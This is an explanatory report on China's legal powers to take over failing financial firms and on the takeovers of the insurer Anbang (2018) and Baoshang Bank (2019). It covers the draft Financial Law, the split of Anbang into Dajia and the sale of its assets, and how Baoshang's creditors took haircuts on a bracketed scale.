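# China's State Takeovers of Failing Systemically Important Firms

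## Who takes over a failing firm in China, and with what powers

In Chinese financial law, a takeover (接管, *jieguan*) is an order by which regulators suspend a company's owners and managers and appoint a team to run it for a fixed period. The authorities used it on the insurer Anbang in 2018 and on Baoshang Bank, a lender in Inner Mongolia, in 2019. They issued no such order for the property developer Evergrande and managed its collapse by other means. In all three cases, the firm was too damaged or too dangerous to leave with the people who ran it, but too many others depended on it for the state to simply shut it down. A Chinese AI developer could pose the same problem if its systems proved hazardous after much of the economy had come to depend on them.

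Resolution is the process of dealing with a failed financial firm. The authorities sell it, move its business elsewhere, write down its debts or close it, while trying to keep its vital services running. Somebody usually loses money, and the share of a claim that a creditor loses is called a haircut. A lender who gets back 80 yuan out of 100 has taken a 20 percent haircut. For a long time, lenders to Chinese banks expected no haircut because they believed the state would repay them whatever happened. This supposed promise is called an implicit guarantee because no contract contains it. It matters a great deal in the interbank market, where banks and other institutions make short-term loans to each other. Lenders there who trust the state to repay them have little reason to study the borrower, so they have good reason to stop lending as soon as they lose that trust.

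In everyday use, "systemically important" describes any firm whose failure could damage the wider economy. Regulators also keep narrower, formal lists. Baoshang was systemically important only in the everyday sense, since it had already gone bankrupt when China's central bank and banking regulator published their first list of systemically important banks in October 2021. Insurance Journal's *What Is China's Planned Financial Stability Law and How Will It Work?* (2024), a Reuters explainer, calls Baoshang a "small regional lender", so it would have been an odd candidate for the list anyway.

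### The Party, the regulators and the provinces

The Communist Party makes the large decisions. In 2023 it created a Central Financial Commission under its own Central Committee. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the commission replaced a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, that had coordinated financial stability until then.

Below that level, agencies divide the work by function. The central bank, the People's Bank of China (PBOC), lends to troubled institutions and leads when a failure threatens the whole system. The industry's regulator issues takeover orders. For insurers, this was the China Insurance Regulatory Commission (CIRC) until 2018, when the state merged it with the banking regulator to form the China Banking and Insurance Regulatory Commission (CBIRC). The National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA) replaced the CBIRC in 2023. Provincial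 governments deal with many of the smaller local lenders and often have to find money for them. Courts handle bankruptcy, but a bank can enter it only with its regulator's consent, so judges tend to become involved after officials have decided what to save.

Several funds support these bodies. The best known is the deposit insurance fund, which banks finance through premiums. There are separate guarantee funds for insurance and for trusts, and a newer financial stability guarantee fund for the largest cases.

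### Hainan Development Bank and the implicit guarantee

China had no deposit insurance before 2015, and depositors relied on the implicit guarantee. When Hainan Development Bank failed in 1998, the local government paid individual depositors but not businesses because it could not afford both, according to Wang's *Depositor Protection in the Chinese Bank Insolvency Regime*. Wang adds that the businesses were never paid, though this claim relies on a 2007 article.

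So the guarantee had a gap from early on. Households had priority, and a company's deposit was only as safe as the budget of the government behind the bank. People still believed in the guarantee, however. Over the next two decades, even large creditors of distressed banks generally got their money back in full, until the Baoshang takeover of 2019 made large creditors bear losses. Wang thinks the belief outlasted even the introduction of formal deposit insurance, partly because the authorities value social stability so highly that people expect them to step in.

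### The powers in force in 2018 and 2019

The power to take over a bank comes from Article 38 of the Banking Supervision Law, which took effect in 2004. Under its broad test, the regulator may take over a bank or push it into a restructuring when the bank has suffered, or may suffer, a credit crisis that seriously affects its depositors and other customers. The Commercial Bank Law has a similar test and caps a takeover at two years. Article 144 of the Insurance Law gave the insurance regulator a parallel power over insurers whose solvency had become seriously inadequate, or whose breaches of the law harmed the public interest and put their solvency in serious danger. Those takeovers were also capped at two years.

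Under both regimes, a takeover changed who ran the firm but left its debts intact. Neither regime expressly gave the takeover team power to reduce creditors' claims, so reducing them required the creditors' agreement, a clause in their contracts, or a bankruptcy court.

Regulators also had milder tools. Under Article 37 of the Banking Supervision Law, they could suspend part of a bank's business, restrict its dividends and asset sales, replace directors, and order a shareholder to sell its shares.

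The third piece was the State Council's Deposit Insurance Regulation, which took effect on 1 May 2015. It covers each depositor at each bank for up to 500,000 yuan of principal and interest combined. It excludes deposits from other financial institutions and the wealth-management products sold at bank branches, which some customers mistake for deposits. According to official figures, the limit fully covers more than 99 percent of depositors. The depositors who can lose money are therefore few and large, mostly companies and other banks.

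Under Article 18 of the regulation, as Wang describes it, the fund's managers may do more than pay depositors. They may also give guarantees, share losses or provide support so that a healthy bank will take on a failed bank's business, but they must choose the option that costs the fund least. The clause allows the state to pay for a rescue without calling it one, and Wang worries that its vagueness invites abuse.

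The rules on when payment starts are unclear. Under Article 19, depositors should be paid within seven working days of any of three events: the fund's manager joins the takeover, the manager acts as liquidator, or a court accepts a bankruptcy petition. But the Banking Supervision Law, which ranks higher, reserves takeovers to the banking regulator, and no law lets the fund's manager serve as liquidator. Wang concludes that only the court's acceptance of a petition is a clear legal basis for payment. A company wholly owned by the PBOC now manages the fund. The PBOC set it up in a hurry on 24 May 2019 to pay Baoshang's depositors and did not announce its powers.

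In 2022, runs hit Yuzhou Xinminsheng Village Bank and other small banks in Henan and Anhui provinces. The deposit insurance fund did not pay, and tens of thousands of people could not withdraw their money for months. The authorities did not allow the fund's use in Henan until 2023. The coverage limit of 500,000 yuan gives depositors little protection as long as officials can choose when, or whether, the fund pays.

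### The draft Financial Law

On 20 March 2026 the Ministry of Justice, the PBOC, the NFRA and two other agencies published a draft Financial Law for comment. China has so far regulated finance through separate laws for banks, securities, insurance and futures, which the financial news outlet Caixin (2026) calls a "patchwork". The new law would sit above them. Its eighth chapter covers resolution, and article numbers below refer to the March text, *中华人民共和国金融法（草案）* (2026).

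**Early correction (Article 65).** Regulators would have to run a system of early correction, in which they order a weak institution to fix its problems by a deadline and can back the order with restrictions listed in Article 56. They could limit its business, dividends and executive pay, make it reduce its risky assets, order its main shareholders to add capital, or make the shareholders at fault sell their shares. If the institution did not recover, resolution would have to follow promptly.

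The broad grounds for stronger action include illegal operation, chaotic governance, loss of management control and "major risk", where any of these has endangered, or may endanger, financial order or the firm's survival. Regulators could then arrange a restructuring, take the firm over, place it in another institution's custody, close it, or ask a court to reorganise or liquidate it. They could do this even if the firm was solvent and had enough cash.

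**Who is responsible for which firm (Article 66).** *From Sectoral to Unified* (Zheng, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, describes the division of responsibilities roughly as follows.

| Firm or risk | Who leads | Who else takes part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National banks; securities, fund and futures firms; central financial enterprises and the institutions they control | Central financial regulators | |
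| Local small and medium-sized institutions, local financial holding companies, local financial organisations such as microlenders | The province where the firm has its registration | Central regulators guide, and coordinate between provinces |
| Other financial institutions with nationwide business; private fund managers | The province together with central regulators | |
| Non-financial companies whose troubles carry financial risk | The province and the central ministry for that industry | Central financial regulators cooperate |
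| Systemic risk | PBOC | Ministry of Finance |

"Central financial enterprises" are state-owned or state-controlled groups on a list that the Ministry of Finance keeps. *China's Draft Financial Law and Key Regulatory Insights*, a note by the American law firm WilmerHale, puts their number at about 27 and includes city commercial banks among the firms that are the provinces' responsibility.

On a literal reading of this division of responsibility, the government of Inner Mongolia would handle a bank like Baoshang, with guidance from Beijing, although the central authorities took Baoshang over themselves in 2019. They could still take charge under the last row of the table, since the PBOC leads wherever risk is systemic. Article 66 contains no test for when a local failure becomes systemic. Presumably the Central Financial Commission would decide, because Article 4 makes a central decision-making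 body for financial work responsible for "top-level design" and coordination of financial stability, and that body can only be the commission.

Under Article 67, the central regulators could appoint a custodian or a takeover body to run the firm, sell its assets, halt its trading and revoke its licences. They could find another institution to take over its business, or create a temporary bridge institution to do so. They could write down shares and debts or turn debt into shares, if the firm meets conditions that the regulators themselves set. Where they see a possible systemic risk, they could force owners to transfer their shares. They could also order the firm to bring assets back from abroad. If the firm is systemically important, the rest of its group, inside and outside China, would have to help keep its key services running.

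Many financial contracts, especially derivatives, let the other party terminate early when a firm gets into trouble. If all the counterparties did this at once, little would be left to hand to a successor. Regulators could freeze these termination rights for up to 48 hours while they moved the contracts to a sound institution.

The paragraph after the list of tools may matter more than the list, because it lets regulators use these tools without the approval of shareholders and the board, without the consent of creditors and other third parties, and without following certain disclosure rules. Chapter 8 does not guarantee that creditors receive at least as much as they would in a liquidation, a safeguard common in Western regimes. The laws for each sector, or the separate Financial Stability Law, could still provide this guarantee.

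These tools apply only to financial firms. Provinces may use them on local financial organisations, and on other institutions when central regulators guide or authorise them. For non-financial companies, Article 66 assigns responsibility, but Article 67 gives the responsible bodies no tools. Even after the law passed, the takeover power would not cover a developer like Evergrande or a technology company without a financial licence.

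**Who pays (Article 69).** Internal rescue comes before external rescue. Shareholders and the people who actually control the firm must take losses first. The firm must exhaust its own means, its main shareholders must add capital where they have promised to, and those at fault must pay compensation and return misused funds and dividends. If the trouble threatens a region's stability and market methods have failed, the province brings in its own resources. The deposit insurance fund and the industry guarantee funds also take part at this stage. The financial stability guarantee fund is for major risks that seriously endanger financial stability, and the PBOC backs it as lender of last resort.

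Zheng and colleagues see this as an attempt to end the expectation of guaranteed repayment. The text supports that reading for shareholders but is less definite about creditors. Article 69 does not rank creditors, and Article 67 makes writing down debts optional. Little in chapter 8 would stop officials from using public funds to repay every lender of a failed bank once the owners had lost their stake. The conditions for using public money are also left to later rules.

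The funds are also small relative to the assets of Chinese banks, which exceed 400 trillion yuan. The deposit insurance fund held 121.6 billion yuan at the end of 2019, according to Insurance Journal, and Baoshang used up more than half of it. At the end of 2022 the balance was 54.94 billion, according to Wang. The financial stability guarantee fund had raised an initial 64.6 billion yuan in 2022. In a very large failure, most of the cash would have to come from the central bank or state-owned firms. The Party would also keep some control over the funds, since Article 68 has the same central body coordinate their management and use.

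**Lawsuits (Article 70).** A failing firm faces many lawsuits, and the first creditor to seize its assets gains at the expense of the rest. At the regulators' request, the Supreme People's Court could send all civil cases against the firm and its affiliates to designated courts. Courts could also suspend those cases and the enforcement of judgments against the firm's property and shares. Arbitration could stop too if the firm itself asks. A bankruptcy court that later takes over may, after review, recognise the valuations, registered claims and asset sales that officials have already completed. By the time of that review, much of the firm may already belong to others.

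### Where the three bills stand

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws, gave the Financial Law its first reading in June 2026. That draft still had 11 chapters and 95 articles, with resolution in chapter 8, according to the official notes on that session's bills (National People's Congress' *关于《中华人民共和国检察公益诉讼法（草案）》修改情况的说明* (2026)). Caixin's *金融法二审稿亮相* (2026) reports that the second reading ran from 2 to 6 November and that the legislature published the new text for comment on the last day.

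*金融法草案二次审议稿* (李, 2026) lists the four main changes to the bill that Huang Haihua, the spokesman for the legislature's drafting office, announced beforehand: consumer and investor protection, asset management, online marketing and cross-border finance. None concerns resolution. The public sent in 1,127 comments over the summer, some asking for firmer handling of risk at small local institutions, and Huang said the bill already reflected some of the comments. Smaller edits to chapter 8 are therefore possible. Article numbers may also have changed, because the second draft has at least one new clause, on foreign institutions that sell financial services in China.

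The revision of the Banking Supervision Law is older and more detailed. Regulators released a first version in November 2022, and the legislature took up an 80-article draft in December 2025, according to Caixin (2025). That draft, *中华人民共和国银行业监督管理法(修订草案)* (2025), sets out the steps of a bank takeover. The regulator may first send in a rectification team to monitor the bank. If the bank has not recovered after six months, the regulator must move to restructuring, takeover, closure or a bankruptcy petition. A takeover team would collect the bank's seals and account books, represent it in court and trace its assets. It could hand daily business to another bank as custodian, as the authorities did when they put China Construction Bank in that role at Baoshang. During the takeover, the regulator could cut off credit to the shareholders at fault and write down both shares and debts, which would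 fill the gap in the old law. It could also ask the border authorities to stop managers, shareholders and controllers from leaving the country.

At the second reading of the Banking Supervision Law revision in August 2026, the drafters moved the resolution provisions into a separate chapter to match the Financial Law. 金融界 expected a third reading to follow (*20年首次大修！银监法进入二审，银行将迎哪些变化？*, 2026). Huang did not mention the bill among those for the November session.

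The Financial Stability Law has been pending longest. The PBOC released a draft in April 2022, and the legislature gave it a first reading that December. The 2023 reorganisation delayed the second reading until June 2024. Caixin's *New Law to Give Communist Party Bigger Say* (2024) reported that the revised text gave the Party a larger role in preventing and resolving risk. After the Financial Law draft absorbed parts of the bill, some observers expected the legislature to drop it, but a spokesperson denied this in April 2026. Caixin's *China to Advance Dual Financial Laws This Year* (2026) reported that both laws were on the plan for the year. Chinese bills usually pass at a third reading, which none of the three had reached by early November 2026. Until they pass, takeover orders rest on the same thin provisions that regulators used in 2018 and 2019.

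## Anbang: the insurer the state seized, split and sold

Anbang Insurance Group was a private conglomerate in Beijing that sold life policies, pensions and car insurance, and owned stakes in banks, property companies and foreign hotels. In February 2018 the insurance regulator took it over under Article 144 of the Insurance Law. Over the next two years officials paid off or converted its riskiest policies, moved the usable business into a new company, Dajia Insurance Group, and left the rest in the old company for liquidation. They also planned to bring in private owners, but the state still owned Dajia in 2026.

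### How Anbang grew

Wu Xiaohui founded Anbang in 2004 as a car insurer. According to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2020), an account of the takeover, Anbang's expansion accelerated in 2014, when it began selling universal life policies. A universal life policy combines some life cover with a savings account on which the insurer pays interest. Anbang's policies offered high yields and mostly ran for only a few years, so savers could treat them much like bank deposits.

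Anbang pledged the proceeds as collateral for large loans and bought assets with the borrowed money. Regulators told Caixin Global that such loans financed all of its foreign purchases, which totaled about 130 billion yuan in 15 deals. In 2014 it bought the Waldorf Astoria hotel in New York for $1.95 billion. Two years later it paid the investment firm Blackstone about $5.5 billion for a portfolio of luxury hotels. It also bought insurers in South Korea and the Netherlands and a private bank in Belgium. At home it spent 90 billion yuan on 17.8 percent of China Minsheng Bank. It accumulated a 55.5 percent stake in Chengdu Rural Commercial Bank, partly through related companies, and borrowed 9 billion yuan from that bank to help pay for the foreign purchases.

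An insurer needs capital from its shareholders to absorb losses, and much of the capital Anbang reported was fictitious. From 2014 it quintupled its registered capital and added dozens of shareholders to the original eight. Regulators who visited the new shareholders saw many staff in high-end office buildings. The takeover team later discovered that Wu had spent 40 million yuan of Anbang's money renting those offices and hiring the people in them. The team also found a chain of linked transactions that had turned an asset worth 400 million yuan into one worth 40 billion on paper, with the difference booked as profit. Xiang Junbo, who headed the insurance regulator, CIRC, from 2011 until his downfall in 2017, had supervised insurers laxly and encouraged aggressive ones like Anbang.

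Even with honest accounts, the business would have been fragile. Its policies came due within a few years, but a hotel or a stake in an unlisted bank can take years to sell. The Waldorf could not earn room revenue after it closed in 2017 for a renovation that lasted eight years. As long as sales grew, Anbang could pay savers whose policies matured with money from new savers. If sales stopped, it would have to sell assets quickly at low prices. As in a bank run, a policyholder who saw this coming had good reason to cash out early and buy nothing more, which would bring the cash shortage closer for everyone else.

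By the end of 2017 Anbang had sold about 1.5 trillion yuan of policies. Most were short- and medium-term and due for payment between 2018 and 2020, at roughly 500 billion yuan a year. Anbang also had loans or credit lines from 20 banks, so if it had failed to pay savers, the banks would soon have had a problem too.

### The seizure

The authorities detained Wu in June 2017, during a campaign against "irrational" foreign investment and the debt that financed it. Anbang carried on without him until February 2018, when CIRC announced that it would run the company for one year, or two at most. A Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal lists the original aims as raising cash from non-core assets such as hotels, preserving the main insurance business and finding strategic investors. If the takeover team had not finished after two years, the regulator could authorise unspecified "other regulatory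 measures".

In April, the China Insurance Security Fund put 60.8 billion yuan into Anbang. Insurers finance this industry rescue fund through levies, and the Ministry of Finance controls it, according to Zhang, Leng and Chow (2021) of Reuters. The money equaled about 4 percent of the policies that would come due, too little to pay off the savers. The larger effect was probably on their confidence, since they now had a claim on a company backed by the state.

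In May a Shanghai court sentenced Wu to 18 years in prison for fundraising fraud and embezzlement. Prosecutors had accused him of raising more than 723 billion yuan through illicit policy sales by Anbang's property insurance subsidiary. He appealed, but the sentence stood.

Anbang's ownership changed in June, when CIRC's successor, the CBIRC, approved a new charter for the company. The fund then held 60.8 billion shares, or 98.23 percent, according to Fran Wang's *Quick Take*, a Caixin report from that month. The carmaker SAIC and the oil company Sinopec, both state-owned, held the rest, which works out to about 1.1 billion shares between them.

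None of Anbang's private shareholders remained. The law on takeovers did not expressly let regulators cancel shares, but much of Anbang's capital had been fake, which made the private owners' claims easy to dismiss. SAIC and Sinopec presumably kept their stakes because they had paid real money for them, though being state-owned may also have helped.

### Paying the policyholders

The takeover team consisted of 28 people from the regulator. They spent almost a year working out what Anbang owned and owed, searching more than 300 affiliated companies and 8,000 bank accounts. Many assets were in the names of Wu and his associates, so the team had to go to court to recover them.

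At the end of June 2018, Anbang's liabilities exceeded its assets by 82.8 billion yuan, people with knowledge of the matter told Caixin Global. The fund had paid in its 60.8 billion yuan two months earlier, and if the June figure included that money, the shortfall before the payment was more than 140 billion yuan. Either way, Anbang was insolvent and could not have met its obligations by waiting for its assets to mature.

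In March 2019 the authorities approved a plan to split Anbang. That June they announced the creation of Dajia, a successor firm that would take over Anbang's usable business.

| | Dajia | Old Anbang |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policies | About 700 billion yuan, converted to terms of five years or longer | Almost 800 billion yuan, for repayment at maturity |
| Business | Life insurance, pensions, asset management and car insurance | No new policies |
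| Other assets | Four foreign projects, including the Waldorf | Assets linked to Wu, including the stake in Chengdu Rural Commercial Bank |
| Plan | Return to profit and find new investors | Give up its licence and close |

The CBIRC ended the takeover on 22 February 2020, at the two-year limit. It announced that about 1.5 trillion yuan of risky short- and medium-term products had come due before January without delay or default. Caixin Global's *Anbang to Disband and Liquidate as Restructuring Ends* (2020) reports that Anbang paid out about 800 billion yuan and the other 700 billion became longer policies at Dajia. The official claim therefore holds only if converting a policy counts as paying it out. Savers who converted were still owed their money, but it stayed with the insurer for at least five more years.

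It is harder to say where the 800 billion yuan came from. Bank loans supplied an estimated 83 billion and asset sales about 75 billion, according to sources cited in Caixin Global's *Regulator Ends Two-Year Takeover of Fallen Anbang Insurance* (2020). Together with the rescue fund's injection, that makes about 219 billion, a little over a quarter of the total. The rest presumably came from maturing bonds, deposits and other ordinary investments, and from premiums on new policies. The loans also moved part of the burden to the banks, including the state-controlled China Construction Bank.

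Some assets sold easily because they were shares in listed companies, with a market price and a clear owner. In the second half of 2019 Dajia raised 11 billion yuan from shares in a state construction company and the developer Vanke, and another 14.7 billion from a 1.65 percent stake in China Merchants Bank. The stake in Chengdu Rural Commercial Bank was harder to sell. The team offered 35 percent of the bank for 16.8 billion yuan in December 2018 and found no buyer. A year later it offered the whole 55.5 percent for 26.2 billion, but by March 2020 ownership disputes had held up that sale. If policyholders had all demanded their money in early 2018, Anbang would have had to try to sell such assets within weeks.

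The takeover prevented a run. Gary Liu, who heads a financial research institute in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that regulators had "probably done their job", since no disturbance was visible from outside. Most policyholders either got their money on time or held a claim on an insurer that survived. Dajia collected nearly 150 billion yuan in premiums in 2025, and its asset management arm managed 1,016.3 billion yuan in March 2026, according to 金融界's *“80后”张震获批出任大家资产总经理* (2026). Its property insurer, long the weak part of the group, made its first profit in 2024 and earned 137 million yuan in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Dajia Insurance Property Unit Posts Profit Jump Amid Sector Recovery* (2026).

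In September 2020 the old Anbang said that it would apply to the regulator for dissolution and liquidation.

### The foreign assets

When the takeover ended, the sale of the foreign assets looked nearly complete. The team had sold eight of the 15 purchases and was selling three more. It expected these 11 deals to bring in 80 billion yuan at the agreed prices. The remaining four had gone to Dajia.

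About half of that sum was probably the $5.8 billion (roughly 40 billion yuan) sale of the Blackstone hotels to Mirae Asset, a South Korean investment group. Mirae agreed to the purchase in September 2019, but the deal collapsed during the pandemic. Dajia has since been selling the hotels one at a time and has borrowed against some of the others.

Prices have been poor. In November 2026 the InterContinental in Chicago was close to a sale for just over $150 million, or about $200,000 a room, according to 金融界's *大家保险拟逾1.5亿美元出售芝加哥洲际酒店 单房作价较峰值缩水近七成* (2026). Its valuation had reached $508 million around the time of the takeover. In October 2026 a group led by the hotel investor Gencom bought the InterContinental in Miami for $300 million, according to Echikson's *Gencom-Led JV Buys InterContinental in Downtown Miami for $300M* (2026).

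The Waldorf has cost more. In 2020 Caixin Global's sources put the renovation at around $1 billion and expected it to end that April. It took until 2025 and cost more than $2 billion, according to Cryan's *How big a trophy?* (2026). Including the purchase price, Anbang and Dajia have spent about $4 billion on the building. Cryan expects Dajia to ask for more than $1 billion for the hotel, shops and restaurants. Dajia is selling the 372 apartments separately and had closed 63 sales by June 2026. Even so, people in the industry doubt that Dajia can recover its costs.

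The last of Anbang's foreign financial businesses were sold in 2025. Woori Financial Group of South Korea completed its purchase of two life insurers, Tongyang and ABL, on 1 July for 1.55 trillion won, or about $1.14 billion. Caixin Global's *Dajia Insurance Closes Book on Anbang’s Global Empire With Final Asset Sales* (2025) puts Tongyang's share of the price at 1.28 trillion won. Anbang had paid roughly $1 billion for its first stake in Tongyang and later bought more, so it probably lost money on that investment. ABL sold for 265.4 billion won; Anbang had bought it from the German insurer Allianz for just under $2 million. In March, a regional arm of the French banking group BPCE bought the Belgian bank Nagelmackers, for which Anbang had paid 296 million euros.

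### The search for new owners

In February 2020 the CBIRC said that it planned to privatize Dajia and that its advisers had an idea of who the investors would be. Sources told Caixin that a private Chinese company, a state-owned company and a foreign company would each take about 20 percent, and that the rescue fund would keep about 33 percent for a transitional period. Bloomberg had reported in 2018 that two foreign firms, the American investment firm Cerberus and the reinsurer Swiss Re, had discussed investing in Anbang.

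No such group of investors appeared. In July 2021 the fund tried to sell its entire 98.23 percent stake in Dajia, putting it up for auction at 33.38 billion yuan. Sinopec's parent company added its 0.55 percent, which brought the total to 33.57 billion. A sale would have looked like a heavy loss against the 60.8 billion that the fund had put into Anbang in 2018, since the price was only 55 percent of that amount, but like a profit against the roughly 20 billion that the fund had contributed to Dajia's registered capital.

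Dajia had made a profit of 2.9 billion yuan in 2020 and another 4.77 billion in the first five months of 2021, according to Ng's *China puts Dajia Insurance on the sales block for US$5.18 billion*. But nobody bid, even after two extensions. The sellers then cut the price by a tenth, to 30.21 billion yuan, and offered the shares again from 30 August to 26 September. They found no buyer at that price either, the newspaper Times Weekly reported.

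The fund next tried to sell Dajia in parts. In 2024 the group began looking for buyers for its property insurer and its small pension insurer, which had 6.3 billion yuan in assets and had lost almost 160 million the year before. Caixin Global's *Anbang’s Rescuer Seeks to Sell Off Annuity Unit* (2024) attributes the earlier failures to falling investment returns and a lack of industry interest. Both units were still part of the group in July 2026, when the property insurer was trying to sell two commercial buildings next to its new Shenzhen headquarters, according to Caixin Global's *Dajia Insurance Unit Seeks Buyers for Shenzhen Commercial Properties* (2026).

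In July 2026, Dajia's ownership was the same as Anbang's after the rescue. The fund held 98.23 percent, SAIC's parent group 1.22 percent and Sinopec's parent group 0.55 percent. Three searches for investors had failed, and the fund had not recovered its 60.8 billion yuan in capital, Caixin reported that month. Dajia may be worth a good part of that sum as a going concern. But until someone buys it, the fund cannot use the money for the next failed insurer, and the companies that pay the levies bear the cost of waiting.

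The two-year limit on takeovers made little difference to the state's control of Anbang. The limit applies to the regulator's order, and a rescue fund that owns shares faces no similar deadline. Four months after the seizure, the state owned almost all of the company. When the order expired in 2020, the fund remained the owner, and He Xiaofeng, the official who had led the takeover team, became Dajia's chairman.

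This arrangement gave a few officials control over the sale of very large assets, with little outside scrutiny. A court of first instance sentenced Fu Fei, the takeover team's deputy head, to 13 years in prison for taking bribes and abusing his power. Prosecutors accused him of buying a home for over 3 million yuan below its market price through the chairman of the developer Sino-Ocean, and of helping that company acquire a property project in Hangzhou cheaply. Fu appealed, and the case was still open in July 2026, according to the business news outlet Yicai. Caixin reports that the authorities took He away on 9 October 2025 but had announced no case against him by the following July, when Dajia removed his name from its website. By then, the chairman of the rescue fund had become Dajia's Party secretary, and the fund was monitoring the company daily.

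Regulators continue to send officials into weak insurers. According to 中国人民银行's *中国金融稳定报告2025* (2025), the central bank's annual report on financial stability, they dealt with high-risk insurers in 2024 by sending in working groups, replacing managers and placing firms with custodians. They had a separate plan for each company.

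## Baoshang Bank: the takeover that made large creditors bear losses

Baoshang Bank was based in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, and had about 4.7 million customers. On 24 May 2019 the PBOC and the CBIRC took it over because its main shareholder had drained it of money. They protected every household and nearly every business in full, but large creditors, mostly other banks, lost part of their claims. Two banks took on the viable business, and a Beijing court liquidated the rest in 2021. Anbang's savers had lost nothing, so the losses at Baoshang shocked anyone who still trusted the implicit guarantee.

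### How Tomorrow Holding drained the bank

The financier Xiao Jianhua built Tomorrow Holding, founded in 1999, into a conglomerate that owned banks, brokerages, insurers and trust companies. By May 2019, 35 of its companies together owned 89.27 percent of Baoshang, according to the People's Bank of China's *China Financial Stability Report 2021* (2021). Spreading the shares over so many companies helped hide the size of the stake. Three days after the takeover, Caixin's *Baoshang Bank's Creditors Get Added Backstop on Deposits* (2019) cited sources who could say only that the stake was at least 70 percent.

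Tomorrow borrowed from the bank it owned and did not repay the money. Zhou Xuedong, the PBOC official who led the takeover team, described the method in a 2020 article, translated in Pekingnology's *How Tomorrow Group's Baoshang Bank Failed*. Between 2005 and 2019, Baoshang made 347 loans to 209 newly registered shell companies on Tomorrow's behalf. The loans totaled 156 billion yuan, and all of them went bad. Other official accounts round the sum to 150 billion, or nearly 30 percent of the bank's assets.

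By 2017 the interest alone came to as much as 10 billion yuan a year, and Tomorrow did not pay that either. Baoshang still had to pay interest to its own depositors and lenders, so it constantly needed new money. Former employees told Caixin that loans to Tomorrow always had priority and that the bank never pursued the defaulters (*How China Prevented a Local Bank Crisis From Snowballing*, 2020).

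Tomorrow also used its Baoshang shares to raise money. Between 2011 and 2017, New Times Trust, a trust company Tomorrow controlled, raised tens of billions of yuan for Tomorrow's companies by selling hundreds of investment products backed by those shares. Tomorrow was draining money from Baoshang, so the investors' security was stock in a bank that was being stripped of its funds.

The bank's managers copied the method. Li Zhenxi, chairman from 2008, set up a smaller web of companies that borrowed from Baoshang, and investigators linked him to about 50 billion yuan of bad loans. Under Li, the bank also spent 300 million yuan on art and antiques to suit his taste. Auditors later found that most of the pieces were fakes and valued the collection at 8 million yuan.

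None of this appeared in the published accounts. When Baoshang sold bonds in December 2015, it told investors that only 1.60 percent of its loans had been bad that June. Definitions may explain part of the gap, because a bad-loan ratio covers only loans, and some of the money went to Tomorrow through investments in receivables and wealth-management products. But the shell companies had been borrowing for ten years by then, and Zhou could not work out where the reported figures had come from.

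Local regulators should have caught this, but Baoshang had bribed them. Five former officials of the banking regulator in Inner Mongolia took more than 700 million yuan in bribes, about 80 percent of it connected with Baoshang, according to Caixin's *China’s Graft Busters Reveal ‘Shocking’ Corruption Among Local Regulators* (2021). The article draws on a report by the Party's anti-corruption agency. Xue Jining, the former head of the regional branch, took more than 400 million yuan of the total. When Liu Jinming became the regulator's chief in Baotou in 2009, Baoshang gave him 100,000 yuan as a welcome gift and bought him an apartment.

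Between 2009 and 2016 these offices inspected Baoshang on site more than 50 times and never imposed a penalty. The inspectors avoided the riskiest parts of the business. When they found major violations, Xue and a colleague told them to delete the records. The offices also raised the bank's internal risk rating and ignored complaints from the public that an illegal conglomerate controlled it.

Zhou concludes that the bank's Party committee had too little power, since Li made the important decisions alone. That explanation is incomplete because the Party had formal power over the bank through two posts, and the people who held them profited from the scheme. Li was the bank's Party secretary until 2014, and Xue was Party secretary of the regulator's regional branch.

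### Two years of waiting

The authorities detained Xiao in January 2017. That May a special task force started examining his companies and discovered that Tomorrow had taken about 150 billion yuan from Baoshang. The central authorities therefore knew roughly how large the bank's shortfall was two years before they seized it.

They first let Tomorrow look for new investors in Baoshang. It approached private companies and local state-owned firms, but some did not qualify as bank shareholders and others hesitated after seeing the bank's assets. Meanwhile, Baoshang published no annual reports for 2017 or 2018, citing the search for investors, and raised its deposit rates to attract cash.

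Baoshang also kept borrowing from other banks. In September 2018 interbank debts made up 221.1 billion yuan of its 503.4 billion in liabilities. It planned to issue negotiable certificates of deposit (NCDs) in 2019. These are tradable short-term debts that Chinese banks sell to one another and to funds. By the time of the takeover, it owed more than 300 billion yuan to about 700 interbank counterparties. The PBOC feared that a default to any one of them could leave that counterparty short of cash and start a panic in the interbank market.

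Most lenders who gave this much money to a bank without up-to-date accounts must have relied on the state to protect them, which supports the official view that they deserved to lose some of it. But officials had known since 2017 that Baoshang was insolvent and had let it keep borrowing, so some of the lenders who lost money in 2019 had made their loans after the state knew.

### The takeover and the payout rule

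The takeover order, issued on Friday 24 May 2019, was for one year. Zhou's team took over management, and China Construction Bank, one of the largest state-owned banks, ran the daily business as custodian. Branches stayed open. Baoshang stopped trading NCDs and repurchase agreements (short-term loans secured on bonds) so that other institutions could not rush to withdraw their money.

On the Sunday, the two regulators announced that they would protect all personal deposits in full, with interest. They would also fully protect corporate deposits and interbank claims of up to 50 million yuan. As Wang points out, that limit was a hundred times the 500,000 yuan in the deposit insurance rules. The protection also covered lenders whom those rules exclude. The team would negotiate with anyone who had a larger claim.

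The terms for larger claims came out piecemeal. The first reports said that companies would get at least 80 percent and financial institutions at least 70 percent. A few days later, the sources for Caixin's *Five Things to Know About the Baoshang Bank Takeover* (2019) described a scale for the principal of interbank claims:

| Size of interbank claim | Share guaranteed |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 100 million yuan | 100% |
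| 100 million to 2 billion yuan | At least 90% |
| 2 billion to 5 billion yuan | 80% |
| Above 5 billion yuan | 70% |

On 6 June the PBOC announced an average of about 90 percent for large creditors. These figures are compatible if the scale works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the part of the claim inside its bracket. An official from the takeover team indicated that it does in an interview translated by China Banking News, when he spoke of an "installment-based calculation" for claims over 50 million yuan. If a single rate had applied to the whole claim, a bank owed 101 million yuan would have received about 91 million, less than a bank owed 100 million.

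Under the bracket method, a bank with a claim of 200 million yuan receives the first 100 million in full and 90 percent of the second 100 million. The total is 190 million, a haircut of 5 percent. The bank would receive 180 million at a flat rate of 90 percent, and only 140 million at the 70 percent rate in the first reports.

The guarantee applied to the net claim, after subtracting whatever the creditor owed Baoshang. If the same bank had borrowed 60 million yuan from Baoshang, its net claim would be 140 million. It would receive 136 million of that and no longer have to repay the 60 million, so its loss would fall to 4 million.

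The largest creditors recovered a smaller share of their claims. A creditor owed 6 billion yuan would recover 4.91 billion, or about 82 percent. On this reading, the 70 percent in the early reports was the rate for the last part of the very largest claims, and no creditor's total recovery was that low.

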